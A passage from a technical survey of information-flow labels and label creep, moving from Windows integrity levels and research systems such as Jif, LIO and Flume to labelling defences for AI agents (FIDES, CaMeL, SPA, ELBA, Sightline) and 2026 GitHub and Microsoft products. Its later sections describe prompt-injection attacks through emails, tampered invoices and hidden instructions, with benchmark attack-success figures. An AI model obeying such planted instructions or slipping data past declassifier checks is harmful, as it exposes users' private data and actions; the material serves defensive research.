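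All these conditions applied to Android at once, so its history can't show how much each contributed. The comparison with Fedora suggests that uniform apps did the most to let Google remove the unconfined type, while the tests and the missing switch kept phone makers and owners from undoing the work. It also helped that Google could pay engineers to maintain an increasingly complex policy for more than a decade, which a company with a few Linux servers cannot do.

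### Windows and the rule that would have asked too often

Microsoft added mandatory integrity labels to Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. Each program and file has a level, usually Low, Medium, High or System, and a program may not write to anything above its own level. Most of a user's programs and files are Medium. Internet Explorer ran at Low when it visited websites, so an attacker who took over the browser could still read most of the user's files but could not alter them or tamper with Windows itself.

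This is Biba's rule on writing. Microsoft left out the matching rule on reading, so a Medium word processor can open a Low file that came from the internet. If the file exploits a bug in the word processor, the attacker gains control of a Medium program and can change the user's documents.

Enforcing the rule on reading would have meant more confirmation prompts. People download files to use them, so Windows would have had to show a prompt whenever a normal program needed to open a downloaded file. Vista users already had to confirm many actions that required administrator rights, and they complained so much that Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7. Like SIGMA's confirmation key, a prompt for every download would probably have meant little to the people approving it.

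Current versions of Windows still enforce the ban on writing upwards, and browsers such as Chrome use low integrity levels to contain the parts that process web pages. Like Android's types, the levels come with the software, and most users never learn that they exist.

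## Research on finer-grained labels, 1997 to 2024

SELinux and Windows avoid label creep by not tracking information once a program has read it. University researchers tried to track it without causing label creep. The high-water mark raises the label of a whole session because the system can't track data inside a program, so it has to treat everything the program writes as depending on everything it has read. If the system tracked each variable instead, a program that had read a payroll file and a medical file could still write a report labelled only payroll, provided no medical data went into it. Carrying labels along with data as programs copy and combine it is called information-flow control.

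### Letting each owner declassify

Finer labels slow label creep but do not reverse it. Combined data still takes on the restrictions of all its sources, and someone has to lift them. In the military systems, a security officer or a trusted subject did this. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) proposed letting each owner of the data lift their own restrictions but nobody else's.

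In their model, a label names one or more owners and lists the readers each owner allows. Under the label {o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}, only r₂ may receive the data, because only r₂ is on both lists. When a program combines two values, the result gets this label:

owners(L₁ ⊔ L₂) = owners(L₁) ∪ owners(L₂)

readers(L₁ ⊔ L₂, o) = readers(L₁, o) ∩ readers(L₂, o)

If an owner does not appear on one of the labels, that label places no limit on the owner's readers.

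In one of their examples, medical researchers (R) want to analyse patient records with a statistics package that belongs to someone else (S). The package uses its own private database.

1. The researchers label the records {R: R, S}. The package may read them but can't release them to anyone else.
2. The package's database has the label {S: S}.
3. The analysis uses both, so its result is labelled {R: R, S; S: S}. Only S is on both lists, and the researchers cannot read their own result.
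4. S removes its restriction from the result, which leaves {R: R, S}. The researchers can now read it. The database keeps its label.
5. The researchers remove their restriction as well, and anyone may read the study.

If S had tried to publish the result at step 4, the researchers' half of the label would have prevented it. A single merged list of readers could not do this, because it would not record who imposed each restriction. As in other mandatory schemes, the system still enforces the labels on every program that lacks an owner's authority, but no central office decides who may read what.

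The full example needs four declassifications, including an earlier one by a trusted program that strips names from the records. Nobody can tell from the labels whether any of them is wise. Publishing the study is safe only if it covers enough patients that nobody can identify an individual, and the researchers have to judge that themselves.

Trusted subjects also remain. In a second example, a bank's customers own their account data, but the bank needs to add each deposit to its total assets. A small program called the totaller does this with the authority of both the bank and the customer. Its exemption is narrower than a military print spooler's because it covers only the data of owners who trust it.

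### Explicit and implicit flows

Myers and Liskov wanted the compiler to check most labels before a program runs, because checks during a run slow the program down and a failed check can itself reveal something about the data. Myers's *JFlow* (1999) added labels of this kind to Java. The programmer labels the variables, and the compiler rejects any program that might move information to a less restrictive label. JFlow's successor, Jif, became a standard research tool.

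The compiler has to look for two kinds of flow. In this program, `secret` is either true or false:

```
copy = secret
leak = false
if secret:
    leak = true
```

The first line is an explicit flow because it copies the secret directly. The other three lines are an implicit flow. They never copy the secret, but `leak` still ends up with the same value as `secret` because that value determines which lines run.

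Watching the program run can miss some implicit flows. If `secret` is false, the last line never runs and `leak` stays false, which reveals the secret to anyone who can see `leak`. A compiler can consider both cases. It treats every assignment inside the branch as dependent on `secret` and rejects the program unless the label on `leak` is at least as restrictive as that of `secret`.

This rule is cautious. The compiler rejects a program that sets `leak` to true whether `secret` is true or false, even though the result reveals nothing about `secret`.

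### How many warnings were false alarms

King, Hicks and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this caution in *Implicit Flows* (2008). They ran a checker based on Jif on six pieces of working Java code: three that log users in and three that encrypt or scramble data. They chose this code because secrets affect its visible behaviour, so real implicit flows should be common in it.

The checker gave 887 warnings, of which 870 concerned implicit flows. King and colleagues reviewed them by hand and judged 725 of the 870, or 83 percent, to be false alarms, meaning the program could never take the path in the warning. The other 17 warnings, which concerned explicit flows, were all correct.

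Most of the false alarms came from exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program. If a program crashes right after checking a password, an outsider may learn something about the result from the crash. Almost any line of Java could in theory cause such an error, and the checker often couldn't rule it out. Of 757 warnings about unexpected exceptions, 706 were false, compared with only 14 of 46 warnings about ordinary branches like the one in the four-line program.

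Ignoring implicit flows would have eliminated all the false alarms but missed 145 of the 162 real leaks. Many of those leaks were minor, such as the length of an encrypted message depending on the length of the original. The study did not rate the severity of each leak. It counted a warning as false unless the researchers could confirm it, which may slightly overstate the number of false alarms.

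Programmers who used Jif had to silence such warnings to get their programs through the compiler. In Civitas, an electronic voting system with about 13,000 lines of Jif code, King and colleagues found 568 places where the program catches an error and does nothing, or roughly one for every 23 lines. In 429 of them the programmers had named the error `imposs`, for impossible. They were probably right in most cases, but the compiler could not check this, and a mistake would make the program ignore a real failure.

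Implicit flows also make labels creep faster. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, ran 56 programs with known security flaws and recorded what share of the values each one stored had a sensitive label. The share rose during most runs and peaked at 20 percent on average. It was 45 percent lower with explicit flows alone than with both explicit and implicit flows.

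Taint tracking, which follows only explicit flows, detected the known flaw in all 46 server programs. It missed leaks in some of the ten browser programs, which included scripts that identify visitors by their fonts or browsing history. Staicu and colleagues attribute the difference to intent, since the server programmers had made honest mistakes, whereas someone writing a spying script may choose an implicit flow to get around other defences. Staicu and colleagues did not claim that their sample was representative, but the result helps explain why taint tracking is common in security tools and full information-flow control is rare.

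### Floating labels and separate compartments

Labels that a programmer fixes in advance do not suit a website where people constantly join and leave. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) introduced LIO, a Haskell library that instead checks labels as the program runs. LIO uses a floating label, which is the high-water mark applied to a single computation.

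This handles implicit flows, because a program has to open `secret` before it can branch on it, and the raised label then applies to every later line, but it also brings back label creep.

Their later paper, *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, illustrates the problem with a website for reviewing conference papers. Alice asks for a list of her submissions. If the program opens every submission to find hers, it also picks up Bob's label and can no longer send Alice a reply. LIO therefore lets programs handle sealed values, whose labels they can read without opening the contents. The program then opens only the papers whose labels allow Alice to see them.

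Sealing alone does not help when the program has to work on the contents. Suppose a user corrects the abstract of a paper. The program must open the old version to merge in the change, and its label would then stay high for the rest of the request, even though it shows the paper to nobody. LIO can do the merge in a separate compartment:

1. The program states the label that the result will have, in this case the old paper's label.
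2. The compartment opens the old paper, which raises the compartment's label, and merges in the new abstract.
3. LIO seals the merged paper under the label from step 1 and closes the compartment.
4. The main program saves the sealed paper without opening it, so its own label has not changed.

Stating the label in advance is a nuisance, and an early version of LIO did not require it. The result took whatever label the compartment had reached. But a label can itself reveal a secret. A compartment could raise its label to Top Secret if the answer to some secret question was yes and stop at Secret if it was no. Any program that could read the label without restriction would then have the answer. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, warn of a similar leak when variables can change their labels during a run. Changeable labels save programmers work,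 but a careless design lets a program leak data through them quickly.

Label creep can also be deliberate. A hostile program can hand over data with a label so restrictive that any program that opens it can do nothing useful afterwards. LIO lets a program set an upper limit on its own label, called a clearance. If the program tries to open data labeled above its clearance, it gets an error it can recover from.

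A compartment works only as long as the main program does not need to read the result. If the program's next step depends on what the result contains, either the program must read it and take on the higher label, or someone must declassify it.

### A wiki on Flume

Jif and LIO require programmers to write in a particular language. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) introduced Flume, which adds labels to ordinary Linux programs. Flume labels each process (a running program) as a whole and does not track the variables inside it.

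This approach is hard to apply to a web server, because one process may serve hundreds of people and would soon carry all their labels. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes an experimental system that deals with this by dividing a process into isolated parts for different users. The Flume team instead started a new process for each request.

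They tested this on MoinMoin, a program for running wikis (websites that visitors can edit). MoinMoin had 91,000 lines of code and checked in 41 places whether a user was allowed to read a page. A programmer who forgot one of these checks could expose private pages, and public records listed at least five recent bugs that let people bypass the checks.

In the Flume version, a small launcher receives each request. If the request comes from Alice, the launcher starts a copy of the wiki that carries her label and can read only the pages open to her. That copy cannot send anything to the network directly. It passes the finished page to the launcher, which has the authority to remove Alice's label and send the page to her browser. The copy then exits, and the launcher starts a new one for the next request.

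Krohn and colleagues changed about 1,000 lines of MoinMoin and wrote about 1,000 new ones for the launcher, together about 2 percent of the original code. Two of the known bugs were still in the wiki, but Flume stopped them from revealing private pages. The researchers also found a new leak, in which a user named Bob could learn that a secret page called `ReasonsToFireBob` existed by trying to create a page with that name and failing.

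The new wiki delivered 18.8 pages a second instead of 33.2, a drop of 43 percent, and handled edits 34 percent more slowly. It also lost some features, including the search index and the count of visitors to each page. These combine information about many users in shared files, so Flume blocked them. Each would have needed its own declassifier, a trusted program that decides what may leave the label, and the team did not have time to write them.

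### Why few developers adopted these systems

Myers and Liskov wrote in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000) that information-flow control had "been difficult to put into practice". Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates found in *Transparent DIFC* (2022) that decentralized information-flow control had seen "little-to-no adoption" in mainstream systems. They blamed the work of rewriting programs so that they add and remove labels. When several programs must work together, separate development teams also have to coordinate their changes.

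Flume needed changes to little code, but the number of changed lines does not measure the effort an outside developer would need to convert a program. *Practical Fine-Grained Information Flow Control Using Laminar* (Porter, Bond and colleagues, 2014) reports similar figures for Laminar, which labels individual pieces of data inside Java programs as well as files. Converting four programs meant changing less than 10 percent of the code, and the programs ran 5 to 56 percent slower. The people who converted the programs for Flume and Laminar had designed those systems themselves. An outside developer would first have to learn the system, then work out which lines to change.

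Finding mistakes is also unusually hard. Efstathopoulos and Kohler pointed out in 2008 that a programming error can look exactly like an attempted attack. An ordinary system would tell the developer what went wrong, but in these systems the error message could leak protected data. That can leave developers guessing, like the administrators in Xu and colleagues' study.

These explanations are plausible, but they come mainly from researchers who were proposing a new system as the remedy, and they aren't based on surveys of developers who had considered and rejected the older systems. Weak demand, a major reason the Orange Book's upper classes failed, may have mattered as much as the effort of rewriting software.

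In all these designs, reducing label creep takes more work. A single label for a whole session is easy to assign, but it creeps. Labels on smaller units creep less, but someone must assign more of them and decide more often what may leave a label. Porter and colleagues give the example of a program that finds a meeting time for Alice and Bob without showing either of them the other's calendar. The program reads both calendars, so the time it picks carries both labels, and Alice and Bob must each supply a declassifier before anyone else can see it. Bob's might check that the output is only a date and doesn't mention his holiday in Las Vegas.

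Somebody has to write that check, and it is easy to make it too weak. A malicious program could choose a Tuesday if Bob is going away and a Thursday if he is not, and its output would pass a check that only confirms it is a date. A weak check would also be harder to notice than label creep, because a declassifier that releases too much causes no error.

Liu and colleagues designed T-DIFC to work without developers changing their programs. Many programs already log when they start serving a particular user, and T-DIFC switches labels when such an entry appears. The researchers surveyed 15 popular open-source programs and found the approach workable, and they detected no slowdown in tests on a file server. But an administrator has to read each program's logs, write patterns that recognise the right entries, and decide where each user's data may go. If an update changes the wording of a log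 entry, the pattern may no longer match, and the administrator will have to notice and repair it.

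## Labels inside AI agents: designs and experiments, 2025 and 2026

Jif and Flume could keep labels narrow because ordinary software has separate parts whose inputs can be tracked. A compiler can work out which variables feed a line of code, and an operating system can record which files a process has opened. A language model reads its whole context as one stream of text, and any word in that stream may influence any word it writes, so a checker can't tell from the code which email a sentence in the reply came from.

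*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google and several universities, concludes that when a model takes in data from several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries all their labels. This is the high-water mark rule applied to a model's context instead of a login session.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for software developers, gives an example with ordinary email. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered messages in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no right to see them yet. Each email's label lists the people who may read it, and anything based on both emails may go only to people on both lists:

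{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Once the agent has read both emails, it can't reply to Marco or Priya without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him without asking.

The rule prevents a leak here, since the agent might well quote the sales figures. But it would also block a reply that tells Marco only that Alex is away until Monday. Reader lists can shrink faster than access did under the military categories, because two private emails with different people are enough to leave Alex as the only reader.

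Integrity labels behave much the same way. They often have just two values, trusted and untrusted, and one untrusted web page makes the agent's whole context untrusted. If the policy then forbids consequential actions such as payments, the agent can do little except report back.

Not all of this is label creep, because models do use most of what they read. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 families of related repositories, and found that between 12 and 14 percent of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. The cautious rule was therefore right about most inputs on a single call. But an agent makes many calls in a row and feeds each result into the next, so unwarranted labels can build up over a task. *Sightline* also counted an input as used if it affected only the format of the answer, even though the format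 may reveal nothing sensitive.

### How FIDES keeps the context clean

FIDES keeps restricted data out of the model's context instead of trying to work out what the model did with its input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* illustrates the method with a user who asks an agent to read the top three emails, any of which an attacker could have written, and to add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it.

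1. FIDES labels the user's request trusted and public. The model reads the request and calls the email tool.
2. The tool returns the emails with their labels. Their text is untrusted and would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model sends a question about that variable to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools: does any of these emails request a meeting? The answer must be true or false. FIDES enforces this with constrained decoding, which prevents the second model from producing anything else.
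4. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. The label records that the answer comes from untrusted data and that it can only be true or false.
5. The main model opens the answer. If it is true, the main model asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants. These go into another variable, which the main model does not open.
6. The main model calls the calendar tool and gives it the name of that variable. Before the call runs, software outside the model compares its labels with the policy. If the policy accepts decisions that depend on untrusted data only through a true-or-false answer, FIDES fills in the details and adds the event.

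The variables serve the same purpose as LIO's sealed values, and the quarantined model works like one of LIO's compartments. FIDES hides a result only if the result's label is more restrictive than the context's, so the main model still sees every result that would leave the context's label unchanged.

An attacker who controls one of the emails can still influence the true-or-false answer and put false details into the event, but can't make the agent send files or transfer money instead.

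FIDES enforces two basic rules. A consequential tool call must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people whom its label lists as readers. A more lenient policy allows a call that meets either rule. The agent may then send data to someone the label doesn't list, but only if no untrusted text could have prompted it to.

These rules do not cover implicit flows, which the Jif compiler looked for. If an agent republishes an old press release only when a confidential file mentions layoffs, publishing the release reveals that the file mentions them. To block this, FIDES would have to forbid almost every public action after the agent has read anything confidential, so its designers accepted the gap.

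In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) track implicit flows in a small programming language for agents. They warn that protection without such tracking is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because a program can then leak data efficiently through its choices. Their own guarantee is only probabilistic, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

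### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. As Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model interprets emails or web pages while the program runs. The privileged model never sees the results. Every value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking that record.

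In FIDES, the main model can look at an answer before choosing its next step, while CaMeL's privileged model has to plan for every case in advance. CaMeL can therefore handle a request to forward the last three emails to a colleague, but not a request to follow whatever instructions are in the landlord's email. Its tool policies can express finer rules than a two-valued label can, such as requiring that a bank account number come from the user, but its protection depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

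Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, checks a complete plan before any of it runs. The planner writes out every step, including branches and loops, and a checker works out a label for each value. A step inherits the labels of its inputs and of any decision that determines whether it runs, so SPA covers implicit flows. Other data the agent has read does not affect the step's label, which limits label creep. If any tool call breaks the policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not let the planner try again, because the planner might keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

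SPA also keeps labels on results that the agent saves for later. Suppose an agent fetches an invoice on Monday, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay yesterday's invoice. The planner receives only a description of the stored invoice, and the account number keeps its untrusted label when the plan uses it. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan, whether or not anyone tampered with the invoice.

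### Agents that write typed programs

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that lets an agent read data before it decides what to do but requires it to act through small Haskell programs. A Haskell program's type describes what the program may do as well as what it returns, and ELBA checks each program's type before running it.

One of their examples is an agent that compiles bibliographies. The function that writes to the file accepts only entries of a special type, which the agent can get only from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can sort and filter entries but can't make one up. In a test on 100 topics, ELBA wrote 925 citations with no wrong authors, years or identifying numbers. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

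ELBA uses LIO, the floating-label library, unmodified for its information-flow labels. An agent that needs to read an untrusted page can start a subagent inside one of LIO's compartments. Unlike the quarantined model in FIDES, which has no tools, this subagent keeps its tools, and LIO blocks only the calls that the subagent's label rules out.

The guarantee covers the surrounding application as well as the agent, but only if developers write all of it in a language like Haskell, which few use. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL to run the same tests, mainly because it calls the model again after reading data.

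### What enforcement costs

Researchers tested all four systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the workplace chat program Slack. It has 97 user tasks, along with attacks that hide instructions in the data. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

| System | Model | Tasks | Completed without enforcement | Completed with enforcement |
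|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | All four environments | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | All four environments | 61% | 50% |
| Ordinary agent | o1 | All four environments | 84% | 44% |
| FIDES | o1 | All four environments | 78% | 61% |
| SPA | GPT-5.4-nano | All four environments | 53% | 29% |
| CaMeL | Four models | Slack only | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |
| ELBA | Four models | Slack only | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 |

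The first four rows are unweighted averages over the environments, while SPA's average gives more weight to the office tasks. Zhou and colleagues produced the CaMeL and ELBA figures with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Each team chose its own labels and policies, so the table is better for judging how much performance each system loses to enforcement than for ranking the systems. The comparison between CaMeL and ELBA is fairer because Zhou and colleagues ran both on the same tasks, though they also built ELBA.

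Enforcement cut the ordinary GPT-4o agent's completion rate in half. FIDES recovered part of the loss, but with enforcement off it completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or didn't use the quarantined model when it should have. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, handled the variables much better.

The averages combine very different results. On Slack tasks, enforcement reduced the ordinary GPT-4o agent's score from 93 percent to 20 percent. On travel tasks it made no real difference, because the policy allowed most of the necessary tools in an untrusted context. How much enforcement lowers the score therefore depends heavily on which actions the policy treats as consequential.

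Some failures happened because the agent read data it didn't need. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the agent listed all the channels anyway, which made its context untrusted. In other failures, the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is exactly what an attacker uses prompt injection to make it do.

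A better model can fix only the first kind of failure. The FIDES team judged that 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions after reading data. If FIDES completed every other task, it would score about 56 percent in banking and 57 percent in Slack. With o1 it already scored 56 and 54 percent. Raising those scores much further would require a looser policy or a feature such as constrained decoding, which the team left out of the version it tested. A better model could still raise the scores on the office and travel tasks.

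Later results fit this pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested CaMeL with four models newer than o1, and it still completed roughly two-thirds fewer tasks when they turned its policies on. In SPA's tests, the checker rejected about 53 percent of plans, typically because they passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

With GPT-4o, hidden instructions succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without enforcement, and never against FIDES with enforcement. The labels made the attacks easier to stop, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. In a real office, someone would have to work out which fields an attacker can reach.

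The four newer models withstood every attack in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, even with the policies off. SPA without enforcement let through only 0.4 percent of attacks. Anyone judging from the benchmark alone would turn enforcement off, because it prevented only four successful attacks in 949 runs and lowered task completion by 24 percentage points.

But better attacks will probably get past some models, so Zhou and colleagues also simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent read a hidden instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with the attacker's text. Without policies, up to 42 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, all 2,940 attacks failed, but the agents completed only 40 to 48 percent of the users' tasks. Enforcement thus disrupts everyday work to prevent a failure that users may rarely see.

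### Dropping labels that had no influence

Some researchers let the model read a mixed context and then try to identify which parts influenced its output, so that the software can drop the labels of the other parts. Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller set of messages that would lead to a similar response. Their method then regenerates the response from those messages alone and gives it only their labels, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

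The new response can't quote a message that the model wasn't shown. But the choice of which messages to show may depend on the ones left out, and so reveal something about them, much as a changing label could in early versions of LIO. The method also needs extra calls to the model.

Sightline, from November 2026, measures attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its context, instead of generating the response again. Xu and colleagues proved that in a standard model the effect of a small change in an input can reach the output only through attention. Measuring attention is not enough to decide which labels to drop, because a model can attend to text without using it, or attend only weakly to text that determines the answer. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on examples to identify which text influenced the response, and set its threshold so that on average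 it would miss only a chosen share of true influences.

The test of Sightline used 517 pairs of an input and a tool call, taken from recorded AgentDojo runs in which an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was under attack. Label creep here means the labels that the cautious rule attached from inputs that had not influenced the call. Sightline removed 50.0 percent of it, the best rival method removed 38.3 percent, and the other six removed at most 15.7 percent.

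Sightline's episode miss rate was 3.9 percent. This is the chance that it wrongly drops the label of a true influence picked at random from a random episode, meaning one run of a task. If a run contained 20 true influences and the misses were independent, the chance of losing at least one label would be about 55 percent. Real misses may well cluster, which would lower that figure.

A policy that blocked consequential actions with untrusted labels stopped all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. The promised miss rate also holds only if future inputs resemble those used to set the threshold, and attackers have every reason to write inputs that don't. The answers about which inputs had influenced each call came from other language models, so the measured rates depend on how accurate those answers were.

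Simpler tests of influence are known to miss some cases. For example, deleting an input and checking whether the output becomes less likely fails when the same fact appears elsewhere in the context. With two extra copies of the fact in the prompt, this deletion test was only somewhat better than chance at telling the real source from an unrelated passage. Sightline still told them apart almost perfectly, and it added only about 2 percent to the time the model took to write its answer.

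A model can also judge the output directly. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that does this before sending protected records to a recipient whose rights are unknown. A checking model compares the proposed output with the records and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. It gives no reason, because a reason could also leak the records. The checker can catch a paraphrase that a search for matching text would miss. But the decision to release data then depends on a model's judgement, and the purpose of labels was to avoid that.

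*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. An administrator would then have to set a threshold for how much is allowed. A threshold is easier to relax than a ban, because raising it slightly doesn't look like switching protection off.

### Asking the user less often

When a check fails, an agent can stop or ask the user. Answering frequent questions would probably become a formality, as pressing SIGMA's confirmation key did for many officers. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, try to reduce the number of questions. They point out that in earlier designs, including FIDES, the model had no access to the policies and ran into blocks it could have avoided.

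The PRUDENTIA planner gives the model the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. The model can then predict which calls will fail and plan around them. For example, if a payment doesn't depend on an untrusted web page, the model could make the payment before reading the page.

If the agent can't avoid a block, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data or to approve a single tool call. After an endorsement, the agent can read the data without making its context untrusted. An agent that needs one document for ten later actions would ask the user once instead of ten times. But if it opens one untrusted variable without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and hiding the other variables no longer reduces the number of questions.

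PRUDENTIA has no similar shortcut for confidential data. The user has to approve each call because whether private information may be shared depends heavily on the situation, including who will receive it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* credits this approach with fewer approval requests and no loss of useful work. But users who get fewer requests won't necessarily make better decisions. An endorsement covers everything the agent does with a document, so a careless endorsement can do more damage than a careless approval. If an endorsed document contains hidden instructions, the agent will treat them as trusted for the rest of the task.

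### How agents differ from older systems

Agents follow the same combining rule as ADEPT-50, but they have some ways to limit its effects that older systems lacked. The most obvious is to discard their context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that has to summarise a report in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, after commenting on the same report. Starting with an empty context would be secure, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned.

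Subagents reduce this loss. A subagent can read an untrusted page, return a sealed result and terminate, while the main agent keeps its own context. *APPA* (2026), another labelling system for agents, similarly tracks a separate label for each trajectory, or line of work, so reading in one does not restrict the others.

Discarding contexts helps less when agents keep memory between tasks, just as a new login helped only a little in ADEPT-50. In SPA, for example, a stored invoice keeps its label. If memory kept no labels, an attacker's text could return a day later as trusted data.

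Many agent systems also use simple labels. With only two integrity values, an agent can't accumulate categories until nobody is cleared for all of them, and a developer can understand the scheme quickly. Reader lists lack this advantage because they are no simpler than the military categories were. Two-valued labels also have no middle value, so a single untrusted source makes the whole context untrusted. Suppose one source in a hundred is untrusted and a context draws on 200 sources at random. The chance that the context stays trusted is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

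A bigger difference from ordinary programs is that an agent can change its plan. When a label rule stopped an ordinary program, a programmer had to rewrite the code, but a model can rewrite its own. In ELBA's AgentDojo tests, the models needed an average of 0.1 retries to produce a program that passed the type checker, and only 7 of 2,688 runs ran out of attempts. Rewriting software was one of the main obstacles to adopting Jif and Flume, so labels could take much less work to use with agents.

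People still have to label the data and write a policy for each tool. *APPA* lets developers do this gradually. If a tool has no label, the system marks its output as unresolved, and a classifier can settle the label later within a limit declared in advance. The protection holds only if the classifier is never more lenient than a full set of labels would be.

Working around labels can also make an agent's decisions worse. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious bank transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them. Without looking at them, the agent decided from the amounts alone that a large payment looked suspicious, and it changed the password. Its context stayed trusted and it broke no rule. An agent that knows the policies may have more reason to avoid restricted data, even when the task calls for it.

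Agents are harder to label than older systems because they mix more sources. An administrator can set a payroll program's label once, but an agent may go from email to a web search to a shared document within one task, and nobody knows the task until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app's developer can choose its permissions before anyone installs it, whereas an agent's permissions have to follow from each new request.

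Finer labels would help, but text has no natural units to attach them to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using the boundaries between messages, or labelling text by the website it came from. A label for a whole website would still give the owner's page and an anonymous comment beneath it the same level of trust.

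## Labelled guardrails in agent products and how people run them, 2026

In 2026 Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub added labels for AI agents in four places, all in software that any developer could install. The table gives the status of Agentic Workflows after its October release and of the other three as Microsoft described them in June.

| Product | What the labels do | Status | On by default? |
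|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework | Check each tool call against everything the agent has read | Experimental, Python only | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Check calls to some GitHub tools | Experimental | No |
| GitHub's tool server for agents | Tell the agent how private and trustworthy each result is | Optional feature | No |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Remove untrusted text before the agent sees it | General release | In public repositories |

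Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES on May 20 as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers turn FIDES on with one configuration object. Its integrity label has the usual two values, and its confidentiality label has three: public, private and user identity, which covers data such as passwords and personal details. A tool that takes an action can require a trusted context and limit the confidentiality level of the data it sends out.

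Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, keeps one label for its whole context when a user turns on its experimental flag. Microsoft says the flag so far covers only some GitHub tools and no other servers.

Agents usually reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting them to servers. Microsoft's prototype puts labels in a part of each message reserved for extra information. A label can cover the whole message or a single field. Agents that don't understand the labels ignore them and keep working, which makes the labels easy to introduce but leaves those agents unprotected. In June the scheme was not yet part of the standard, but Microsoft plans to propose it to the MCP community.

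Agentic Workflows lets developers describe a chore in plain English, such as sorting bug reports or updating documentation, and have an agent do it inside GitHub's automation service. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview on June 11. In *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, Rojas (2026) reports that the general release followed on October 28 and that GitHub has published no adoption figures since.

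GitHub's label system is called integrity filtering. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that trust comes from the people who maintain a repository (a project's store of code and discussion). The levels are as follows.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that are already part of the main code |
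| Approved | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Text from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Text from people with no history on the project |

A fifth level, blocked, is for accounts a maintainer has banned. The developer chooses the lowest level the agent may see, and the software removes everything below it.

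### Removing untrusted text or restricting the run

If an agent built on FIDES directly reads a bug report from a stranger, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report. Microsoft lists this among the product's limitations.

By default, FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted text in a variable, as the research version did. Each query to the quarantined model gets one answer with no follow-up, so tasks that need several rounds of reading are awkward.

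Microsoft is considering two further remedies: labelling messages separately, and letting labels lapse when the agent compacts its context by replacing older text with a summary. The second would need care, because a summary of an attacker's text may repeat the attacker's instructions. The label is safe to drop only if nothing based on that text remains.

GitHub's filter avoids label creep more simply, by keeping the agent's minimum level fixed during the run and blocking any text below it, so the agent's own trust level can't fall. This is Biba's original rule on reading, which uses fixed labels instead of a low-water mark.

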